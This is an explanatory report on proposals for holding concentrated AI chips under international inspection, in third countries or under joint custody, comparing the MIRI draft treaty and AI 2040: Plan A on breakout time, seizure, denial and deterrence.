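# Neutral third-country and multinational custody of concentrated AI chips

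## Why the location of concentrated AI chips matters

Third-country and multinational custody of AI chips is a proposed safeguard for international agreements that would limit the training of powerful AI models. No such agreement is in force. Under two of the most detailed plans, states would gather most of the world's AI chips in declared data centres, where inspectors could monitor their use. This would make a limit easier to check, but it would also leave a large, working training cluster in one place, and a government that controls the site might seize it and resume training within days. Custody proposals try to reduce that risk by changing who owns the chips, who holds them, or which country they are in. Several borrow from the nuclear industry, where European states have enriched uranium in jointly owned plants since the 1970s and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps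 a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan.

### AI chips and the reasons for gathering them

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of parallel calculations needed to train an AI model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit data, and to run the finished model. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset on the computing power of large developers, converts each type of chip by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

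Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026). Epoch AI attributes 71 per cent of the total in late 2025 to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, put almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters on American soil in May 2025. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and in late May 2026 it stood at about 760,000 H100-equivalents, at Meta's Prometheus site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) has New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses, in the lead by November with about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 that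 the city of San Diego draws on average.

This concentration makes a compute cap, an agreed upper limit on the computation used to train a model, look enforceable. Large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft of such an agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, locates existing chips and brings them into monitored facilities.

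Inspectors cannot verify how a chip is used if they have not found it, and present hardware does not let them reliably monitor chips remotely. The notes to a related draft, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, present consolidation as the only currently feasible option other than destroying the world's stock of chips. Chips with secure built-in monitoring might one day make consolidation unnecessary, but the notes estimate that developing them would take two to five years, plus time to replace or retrofit old chips.

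Consolidation in this sense would leave the chips in private ownership. A large data centre would stay where it is, under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters, down to 16 H100-equivalents, might have to move their hardware to a larger site and log in remotely, as cloud customers already do. The small clusters matter because they are hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how a data centre looks from outside at different sizes. At 10,000 H100-equivalents it needs a cooling plant that satellites can pick out, at 1,000 it can use the kind of chillers that serve hospitals and supermarkets, and at 100 it fits in a 12-metre container.

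Of the eight proposals for limiting AI that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft includes this step. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which is not in their comparison, also includes it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group around the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the plan in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor to the plan explains that the United States and China would move almost all their chips to licensed data centres open to each other's auditors.

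Gathering the chips also makes them easier to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a facility from a single point, but they do not specify who the operator should be. Whoever controls that point can also keep the chips running when the agreement requires them to stop.

### How fast a single site could train a model

Breakout means openly abandoning the agreement and using the chips for prohibited training. Breakout time is how long it then takes to complete a prohibited training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the question of breakout time for secret projects, which would first have to make chips or build covert data centres. A government that takes over a declared site does not need to do either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might be able to move quickly if the chips were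 intact, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if states had decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them. Their proposal still keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing models.

The arithmetic for one site is short. At its peak an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in FP8, a number format that stores each value in only eight bits and gives up precision for speed. Chips in a real run spend part of their time waiting for data. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assume half the peak rate, on parameters they describe as "realistic but optimistic", which gives about 10^15 operations a second for each chip. Then:

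training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 10^15)

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents performs 10^20 operations a second, so it reaches 10^24 FLOP in about 2.8 hours and 10^26 FLOP in about 11.6 days. It would take about 11 hours to perform the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues attribute to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A site with 760,000 H100-equivalents, the size of Prometheus in May 2026, would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 22 minutes and 10^26 in about a day and a half. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would need about two years to reach 10^24.

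These figures cover only a single run that works at the first attempt, with the code ready and the chips already under control, so they are not breakout times. Real runs crash and restart, and developers use a lot of computation on experiments before the final run. The notes assume half of peak on 16 chips, which is harder to sustain on 100,000 because many more machines have to exchange results. Idle time and maintenance also keep the average power draw of large AI data centres to 60–80 per cent of capacity, according to Epoch AI. If a seized site could compute for only 70 per cent of the time, a run of 11.6 days would take about 16.5.

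The machines are also useless without electricity (roughly 100 megawatts for this site, using Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio), training code, data, and engineers who know the cluster. Some governments that might seize the site would already have more of these than others.

### Seizure by the owner's government, the host or an outside force

If the site were in the United States and owned by an American company, the US government could order the company to start a prohibited run, or could put its own officials in charge. The engineers, the code and the power supply would all be within its jurisdiction, so it would face fewer of the delays just described than any other government. Foreign inspectors could report the run but could not physically stop it.

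A foreign host is less well placed to use the chips. It can police the site and has authority over the grid, but the owner's engineers may leave or refuse to work, and the best training code may be stored abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), discussing the spread of American chips to other countries, acknowledged that states could pool their chips to build one massive model, but thought that nationalising and combining existing data centres "would not be straightforward". This is less reassuring when the chips are concentrated, because they are already in one place.

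An outside force has to cross a border before it can seize the chips. Plan A deliberately exposes its sites to such a seizure. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo proposes that the United States build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's if the deal collapsed. He assumes that the staff would destroy their chips before the enemy could take them. This would serve the plan's aim of eliminating the chips without missile strikes near American or Chinese cities.

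The owner's government might seize the chips before anyone else does. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the plan, describes a government that breaks the agreement and sends in troops to defend its own data centres abroad. The foreign location makes such a seizure harder but does not rule it out. Other attackers may not want to use the chips to train AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* says an adversary might attack a data centre to disrupt an economy, signal political intent or harm a rival, among other reasons.

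### Denial

Denial is a host's or partner's refusal to let an entitled party use or recover its chips, or receive what they produce. A host can do this without anyone entering the building, by cutting the electricity or withholding export papers for the hardware. Kokotajlo describes a remote version in which American and Chinese chips would work only while they received codes from the other country. Either country could then shut down the other's chips by withholding its codes, without taking possession of the hardware.

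A seizure that leads to a prohibited model endangers everyone who relies on the cap, while denial produces no model but harms the owner and the customers who depend on the site. A measure that reduces one risk can easily increase the other. A Chinese code in American chips makes them useless to an American government that breaks the agreement, provided nobody has found a way around the mechanism, but it also lets Beijing switch off American businesses in an unrelated quarrel. Kokotajlo argues that the threat of retaliation would deter Beijing from doing this except as a last resort. He sees the same trade-off with foreign hosts, who would gain "hard power over the GPUs", and he expects some countries to volunteer for that reason.

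### Owner, operator, custodian, host and inspector

Five roles determine who can seize the chips and who can deny access to them. The owner has legal title to the chips. The operator runs them from day to day. The custodian holds them and decides who gets access. The host is the state where they are located. The inspector checks how the chips are being used and reports to the parties.

Amazon owns the New Carlisle site and Anthropic uses it. This arrangement is ordinary; Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power. Amazon and Anthropic are both subject to the law of the United States, which is also the host. So although private firms own and operate the site, the US government has legal authority over every role. It would also appoint the inspectors unless an agreement provided for foreign ones.

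Abroad, different parties can own and use the chips. For Stargate UAE, a large campus planned in the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as owner and OpenAI as user. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* cites reports that G42 would receive a fifth of an annual quota of 500,000 chips and American companies the rest. It was unclear what part G42 would play in managing or accessing the chips it did not own, so ownership had been divided before custody was decided. The Carnegie Endowment suggested joint ventures or subsidiaries, with an American company ultimately responsible, but said this would not settle which country had the final say.

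Each arrangement moves some of these roles and leaves the rest in place, and under all of them the building still stands on some state's territory. Inspection on national soil brings in an outside inspector and changes little else. Siting the chips in a third country changes the host. The owner can keep its title and its engineers, though Kokotajlo suggests that Mongolia might ask for a share of the data centres in return for hosting them. An international custodian would take possession of the chips and decide on access, and it might own them outright, as the IAEA owns the uranium in its Kazakh reserve. Joint ownership divides the title among several states and can put a common company in charge of operations. Its nuclear models are Urenco, which grew out of a 1970 treaty between Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany, and Eurodif, a French-led company with its plant in France.

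### What "neutral" means

People looking for a safe host for AI chips tend to ask for a neutral country, but "neutral" is ambiguous. Legal neutrality is a status under the law of war. A neutral state takes no part in an armed conflict, treats the belligerents impartially and must not let them use its territory for military operations. The belligerents must respect that territory in return. Switzerland and Austria are permanently neutral, meaning they have committed in advance to stay out of future wars. Non-alignment is a foreign policy of staying out of the great powers' military blocs. It carries no comparable legal duties, and a non-aligned state remains free to take sides. In this report, a third country is a host that is neither the chips' owner nor the owner's main rival.

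Plan A requires the host to be a third country but does not require it to be neutral. Canada belongs to NATO, and it qualifies because Chinese data centres there would be within reach of American forces. Mongolia borders China, so data centres there would be within Chinese reach. Legal neutrality could block that access, since a neutral host would have a duty to keep both armies out during a war between the two powers. Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank, is not neutral either, as it belongs to a Russian-led military alliance.

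A legally neutral host is more useful to an international custodian, but the protection it offers is narrow. The law of neutrality applies to wars between other states, while a breakout could happen in peacetime, and the law does not stop a neutral government from seizing the chips for itself.

### The four arrangements

| Arrangement | Roles that change | Government best placed to seize the chips | Who gains a power of denial | Model |
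|---|---|---|---|---|
| National soil under inspection | Inspector | The owner's own | No one new, unless the chips need foreign codes | MIRI draft |
| Third-country siting | Host | The host, or a power whose troops can reach the site | The host; the rival, if it can destroy the site or withhold codes | Plan A |
| International custodian | Custodian, possibly owner and operator | The host | The custodian and the host | IAEA uranium reserve in Kazakhstan |
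| Joint ownership | Owner, often operator | The partner that hosts the site | The host partner, and any partner with a veto | Urenco, Eurodif |

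## The case for leaving the chips on national soil under inspection

The simplest way to control concentrated AI chips is to leave the large data centres where they are and send inspectors in. The fullest plan of this kind is the MIRI draft, a treaty text of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues wrote it to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They published it in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) restates its terms.

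### Training limits and inspectors

Under the draft, anyone may train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without reporting it. Sixteen H100s can do that in about a week. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must first submit the code, the data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site must then approve the run in writing. The draft bans larger runs.

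A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Developers have released many of these models openly, so states cannot stop people from using them but can prevent major improvements.

A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

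Inspection at declared sites is continuous and includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to check that the operator described them truthfully. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every American commercial nuclear power plant. The technical body can also slow the connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections than inference (running a finished model), so chips with slow connections can serve users but cannot train models effectively. If inspectors cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

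### How the chips would be gathered

Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a declared site. The authorities start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and the most dangerous to miss. The plan sets these deadlines, next to the time each cluster would need to train a model to the 10^24 limit:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
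|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Except at the largest sites, the deadlines fall no later than the earliest date a cluster could finish a prohibited run. The deadlines differ slightly from the treaty text, which gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, including the smallest.

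Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are, and Scher and colleagues expect that states could locate the rest within days or weeks. Officials would go to these sites at once to stop anyone from removing chips. To find smaller clusters, the authorities would check manufacturers' sales records, interview the technicians who build and cool data centres, and run sting operations against smugglers.

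Sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay in place once they have cameras and better physical security. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 have to move to a larger facility, where their owners can keep using them remotely. Governments could also buy chips outright or attract owners with subsidised electricity. One suggestion is that the US government could take private property for public use if it paid compensation.

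After that, the rules make it hard for chips to leave the system. A state must give 14 days' notice of any transfer, wait for approval, and update its register every 90 days. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

Some chips would go unmonitored. In *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement*, a November 2025 post, a member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that the total would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents and expects it to fall as chips wear out.

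### What the plan has in its favour

The main advantage of inspecting chips where they are is speed. Most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so inspectors would cover most of the world's stock in the first days by reaching only the largest sites. Moving the chips abroad would first require building data halls, substations and cooling plants in the host country. The MIRI plan also needs some construction, because the sites that receive small clusters may have to expand, but the largest clusters would not have to move.

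Owners and their governments also give up less if the chips stay on national soil. Companies keep their property and their customers, and users keep today's AI services. No foreign host or custodian can cut off lawful users, so the plan adds little risk of losing access beyond the inspectors' power to order a shutdown. A government that would never ship its best chips to another country might still admit inspectors, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do for missiles under the 1991 START I treaty.

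Consolidation also makes enforcement easier. According to the notes on *Article V Chip Consolidation*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, parties could more easily destroy the chips if a state persisted in violating the treaty. The notes say it should usually be possible to shut down a data centre without much collateral damage, so they do not ask states to move sites away from cities. Scher and colleagues add that the prospect of losing the chips should discourage a breakout.

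### Seizure by the owner's own government

If the US government took over an American site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and began a prohibited run, Chinese inspectors would either see the run begin or find themselves locked out, and either would be a warning. If the site had slow cables, engineers would have to rewire it before they could train on it, which would add a delay of unknown length. The warning would be weaker at military and intelligence sites, which a government controls most completely, because the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities.

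The formal procedure is slow relative to how quickly the chips could exceed the limit. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the site ran undisturbed for five days, it could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than forty times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose five days because the ten that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows seemed too long, and they accept that even five may need shortening.

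The Executive Council would then have to decide whether there had been a violation. Since it acts by consensus, the United States could presumably block a finding against itself. An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoided this problem with a council of fifteen that decided most matters by majority. Its members were the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The later version gives control to the two countries whose participation matters most, and its small council can change the rules quickly, but it is of little use against either country.

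Under Article XII, however, a state with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions" on its own judgement, and the Council reviews them afterwards. Sanctions, asset restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first, except in an emergency. After that a state may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The other parties agree in advance not to treat a measured action of this kind as aggression.

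The safeguard against an American breakout is therefore China's willingness to attack data centres in the United States. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to respond with, so these precedents support enforcement against a weaker state much better than against the two countries that own most of the chips.

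### Withdrawal from the agreement

The draft agreement allows a state to leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording taken from earlier arms treaties. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys existing agreements and also recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances.

The MIRI draft makes it difficult to withdraw. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it must help the other parties certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems. All its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment must either be moved outside its territory, to a place under Council-approved control, or be made permanently inoperable. The state remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws.

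These terms bind a government that leaves by the rules, but one that seizes a site has no reason to give notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions.

The clause also brings back the problem of custody. Unless the departing state disables its chips, someone has to receive them outside its territory, and the draft does not specify who. The transfer would take place when relations were at their worst and the owner had most reason to refuse. For parties that want stronger barriers, the paper mentions kill switches held by the rival, chips that need renewed licences from several states, and data centres in third countries. The draft leaves out all three to keep to "minimal deterrence methods".

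### What the answer to breakout assumes

Scher and colleagues raise the objection that intact chips make a breakout too quick. They reply that strong verification, combined with the political will to enforce, should be enough to prevent "rogue states" from building superintelligence. They believe that states can track chips and check their use, so they do not think longer breakout times are clearly worth losing all AI chips.

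The case for leaving the chips on national soil depends mostly on political will. The MIRI post on covert projects describes leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Such leaders would threaten to destroy any AI infrastructure they could not inspect, even if the other side treated this as grounds for military retaliation. The post calls the result "verification at gunpoint". Governments that did not share this fear would never have signed the treaty, which is a reasonable answer to the objection that no present government would behave this way.

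The argument is less convincing for a breakout, when one government has stopped sharing the fear, or thinks it can manage the danger, and the other has to remain frightened enough to attack a nuclear power. Both might have to keep up their resolve for decades, since the proposed halt could last that long. Forethought makes a similar point about Plan A. Presidents change, the economic cost of destroying data centres is certain and immediate, and a few days of hesitation could be fatal.

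How long the world could safely hesitate after a seizure depends on what the chips are for. A training run above 10^24 FLOP breaks the treaty but does not necessarily produce anything new, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. To reach superintelligence, a government would probably need larger runs, many experiments and better algorithms. That could give the other side much longer to respond than the few hours in the single-site calculation.

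The margin shrinks if existing models can do AI research themselves, because a government could then use a seized site for that research without starting a training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. More capable models have appeared since. Scher and colleagues accept that models able to automate much of AI development would also require controls on inference.

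Growth in the stock of chips shortens the time further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind, in which both stop advancing their models while computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret development to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need only 5.74. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring as the warning time shrinks, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, cooperation would fail from the start.

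Gan's figures rest on assumed values and concern secret progress, so they do not measure how long an open seizure would take. But they do show why enforcement that looks adequate when a treaty is signed may not stay adequate. The MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by letting the Council limit annual chip production to replacements and modest growth. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows, so fixing the stock of chips would largely prevent that. But the limit is optional, and both Council members would have to agree to it.

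### Decommissioning the chips

The alternative Scher and colleagues name is to destroy the existing chips and shut down the supply chain that makes them. Rebuilding the industry might take a decade or more and would be hard to hide. No one would need to find a trustworthy host or custodian, because there would be no chips left to seize.

The drawback is losing everything the chips do lawfully. Milder versions would have smaller drawbacks but would also achieve less. Switching the chips off under inspection stops their use, but whoever controls the building can switch them on again. A ban on new production would let the stock run down, since AI chips typically last only a few years, but the breakout risk would remain until the existing chips stopped working.

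Destroying every monitored chip would still leave the hidden ones. If MIRI's guess is right, whoever hid them would then control the largest remaining stock in the world. In one working cluster, 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, and 500,000 could do it in about half an hour. The decade of warning therefore depends on finding nearly all the chips, just as inspection does.

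The case also depends on stopping research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 59,000, and a model that once took 10^25 FLOP to train would need less than 2 × 10^20. Sixteen H100-equivalents could train it in about three hours.

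States could start with inspection and decommission the chips only if verification proved too weak. Forethought doubts that this would work for Plan A, under which the stock of chips grows enormously, because people would be very reluctant to destroy such valuable hardware. The MIRI draft's production limits would keep the stock smaller, but the chips' owners would still be earning money from them when governments had to decide whether to decommission them.

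## The case for siting data centres in third countries where rivals can destroy them

Governments would be reluctant to destroy valuable chips once an agreement had begun to fail. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes arranging for their destruction in advance. The United States and China would keep building data centres after signing a deal, but each would give the other the means to destroy the new ones. If the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly the computing power they had when it began. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project calls the scenario, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a recommendation rather than a prediction.

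### Returning to the position before the deal

The plan is designed on the assumption that the deal might not last. Astral Codex Ten compares the deal with arms control, noting that the START treaties held for decades but the last one lapsed in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years.

The later the deal collapsed, the more dangerous the collapse would be. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo supposes that the deal stops developers in 2029, when they are one year from superintelligence. By 2033 they have many more chips, and if they start racing again they might need only a month. Extra chips speed up AI research because experiments run on them, and so do the AI systems once they are doing the research themselves.

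Kokotajlo calls the remedy reversibility. It is the last of the plan's four principles. The other three are to buy time, publish all research on training AI, and let more companies and countries catch up with the leaders. These make reversibility necessary, because a world that followed only those three would have more chips and more competitors when the deal broke down.

The principle also explains why Plan A slows the development of new algorithms while the stock of chips grows, since a government can destroy a data centre but cannot undo the discovery of an algorithm. Kokotajlo adds that safer kinds of AI may need ten times as much computation, which would be available in a world with plenty of chips.

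Even so, destroying the chips would reverse only part of the progress. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and regulators would then decide which were too dangerous to use. In a critique for Forethought, Tom Davidson points out that a government that broke the deal could start using all the banned algorithms at once. He would instead start by banning new data centres and letting software improve slowly, which would leave much less to destroy. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative".

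The arrangement would spare as much hardware as each country had before the deal and keep it in "cold storage". In the scenario, the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so by then only about 1 per cent of the total would be protected, and rivals could destroy almost everything in use.

### From Mutual Assured AI Malfunction to an agreed threat

The idea of deterring a dangerous AI project by threatening its data centres is older than Plan A. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals would sabotage the AI project of any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Data Center Dynamics, in *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*, listed the methods they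 had in mind, from espionage and blackmailed insiders to cyberattacks and strikes on the data centre.

MAIM does not need a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought it already described relations between the AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They also proposed building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

Plan A keeps MAIM's threat of attack and the data centres' distance from cities, but makes both part of an agreement. It calls the result mutually assured compute destruction. Under MAIM, a state would attack the particular project that alarmed it, against its rival's will and probably on its rival's soil. Under Plan A, both governments would agree beforehand to put all their new capacity where the other could destroy it. A site in the Nevada desert would be far enough from cities for MAIM but would not suit Plan A,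 because China could destroy it only by attacking the United States.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the mutual destruction of data centres would concentrate power less than an off switch that lets its holders cut off their enemies and exempt themselves. Under Plan A, a few governments could each shut down most of the world's AI computing, but none could do so without losing its own. His comments appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

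### Why Mongolia and Canada

The plan offers two ways to destroy the chips. The first is a kill switch that uses the codes each country's chips would need from the other. The owner might hack it, so the plan adds a deliberately crude second method, in which the rival sends troops to the sites in Mongolia or Canada. Kokotajlo recommends using both, though he thinks either might be enough. Some people he consulted could not imagine American companies building in Mongolia, while others thought politicians would never trust a technical device.

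Putting the data centres abroad is meant to keep an attack on them from starting a larger war. If they were in Northern Virginia, China would have to fire missiles at targets just outside Washington, and the United States could easily mistake this for the start of a general attack. Chinese troops could reach sites in Mongolia just by crossing a land border. The United States would lose very valuable property, but nobody would have attacked its territory. Kokotajlo wants the arrangement to be "an off-ramp from World War III rather than an on-ramp", though he accepts that it could still lead to war.

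The arrangement works only if the rival can reach the site before the owner can defend it. Mongolia has no coast and borders only China and Russia, so American reinforcements would have to fly through Chinese or Russian airspace. China would have similar trouble getting troops to Canada. A remote host that neither power could reach quickly would keep the data centres away from cities but would not make them easy to destroy.

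The owner might still prepare a defence in secret. According to Forethought, a government planning to send in troops could also disable the kill switches and disrupt the enemy's forces, and a delay of days could give it enough time to finish the prohibited work. As a safeguard, Davidson suggests forbidding each country from having any military presence in or near the state that hosts its chips.

Choosing sites gets harder with a third AI power. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's capacity and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the deal together.

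### What the hosts would gain and risk

In the interview, Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours said that if she were Canadian, she might well protest the plan. Kokotajlo replied that the choice of countries is open. Mongolia has no AI industry and might fear being left out. Besides a share of the data centres, it could ask for money or for the right to see what happens inside them. Kokotajlo considers the host's power over the chips a large concession by the owners. That power would also let a third government set off the destruction, and he expects hard bargaining over who should have that ability.

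The host would risk becoming a battlefield in a quarrel between two much stronger states. If the deal failed, the host would lose the industry it had built up and might have foreign troops on its soil. Its government would need to agree in advance to let them in, because otherwise the rival would have to invade a country that had done nothing wrong. A later government might withdraw that consent, most likely when relations between the two powers were at their worst.

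Mowshowitz also includes a reaction from the entrepreneur Kyle Corbitt, who cannot see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially on the pitch that Canada is "a soft target for the US". Mowshowitz doubts that this would be one of the harder problems if the economics work out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the two host countries as convenient locations when they are sovereign states with their own interests. Kokotajlo's offer to find another host answers Corbitt's objection better than Friedman's, because few countries are within easy reach of one power but not the other, and those that are could charge a great deal for hosting.

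The owners of the data centres would also have to raise money for buildings that a foreign army was allowed to destroy. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post expects investors to react badly, and guesses that announcing Plan A would cause a market crash 30 to 50 per cent as large as if governments dismantled the whole chip supply chain. Another commenter replied that investors would also see a good chance of progress resuming soon.

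### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Suppose the United States breaks the deal. China can destroy the American data centres, in which case it should expect to lose its own, or it can let the United States carry on. China will destroy them only if the danger this removes is worth more to it than the data centres it would lose:

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *C*

*p* is China's estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the American project continues, and *q* is its estimate if both sides lose their new data centres. *L* is how bad a catastrophe would be, and *C* is how bad it would be for China to lose its own data centres. The table uses illustrative values, with *L* at 100, *C* at 10 and an intact deal worth zero. An alarmed Chinese government puts *p* at 30 per cent and *q* at 10 per cent. A calmer one puts them at 12 and 4 per cent.

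| Outcome | United States | China, if alarmed | China, if calmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The US breaks it and China does nothing | +15 | −30 | −12 |
| The US breaks it and both lose their new data centres | −10 | −20 | −14 |

If the United States breaks the deal, an alarmed China destroys the data centres, because it values doing so at −20 and doing nothing at −30. The United States can foresee this, so it keeps to the deal. A calmer China values destroying them at −14 and doing nothing at −12, so it does nothing, and the United States gains by breaking the deal. The calmer government still thinks there is about a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe, so the threat can fail well before anyone believes AI is safe.

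The threat also weakens as AI becomes more valuable. If *C* rose from 10 to 25, even the alarmed government would lose 35 by acting and 30 by doing nothing. Forethought expects the real loss to be huge, because a country that kept its chip factories and robots could soon replace its data centres. Plan A therefore puts the factories and robots in special zones where the rival can destroy them too. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Carrying it out might also remove less of the danger than China hoped, since the United States could copy its models and methods elsewhere before the data centres were destroyed.

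Davidson thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence counts against the plan. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from launching its missiles, which is the desired result. In Plan A, if the United States broke the deal, the same fear would protect it by stopping China from destroying American data centres.

Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. He described a scenario to 80,000 Hours in which a new president favours AI, there has been some real progress in making it safe, and American companies want to go ahead. Other governments are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, so they give way. He thinks this would still be better than no deal, because the world would have had several extra years to study the risks. He adds that the other governments would destroy the chips if they expected the United States to conquer them. This is a fair reply if governments judge the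 danger correctly, but Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation but also the last chance to catch a false alarm.

### Settling disputes without destroying anything

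Destroying a data centre is a suitable response only to an extreme violation, and most disagreements would be smaller. The scenario describes one in 2031, when a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI models keep learning while they work. The method could be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests that examine a model before its release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other, and eventually both countries ban it.

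*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is barely a procedure for settling disputes. International agreements normally replace some threats with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Plan A would instead make two economies vulnerable to each other and leave the outcome of each dispute to "bargaining clout". The critic asks whether the plan amounts to regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crises, and doubts that either government would sign without knowing what steps would come before the data centres were destroyed.

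Kokotajlo said in reply to the critique that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that open research combined with the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. In the interview he added that governments could use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs, and that he hopes a more formal process run by technical experts will develop over time.

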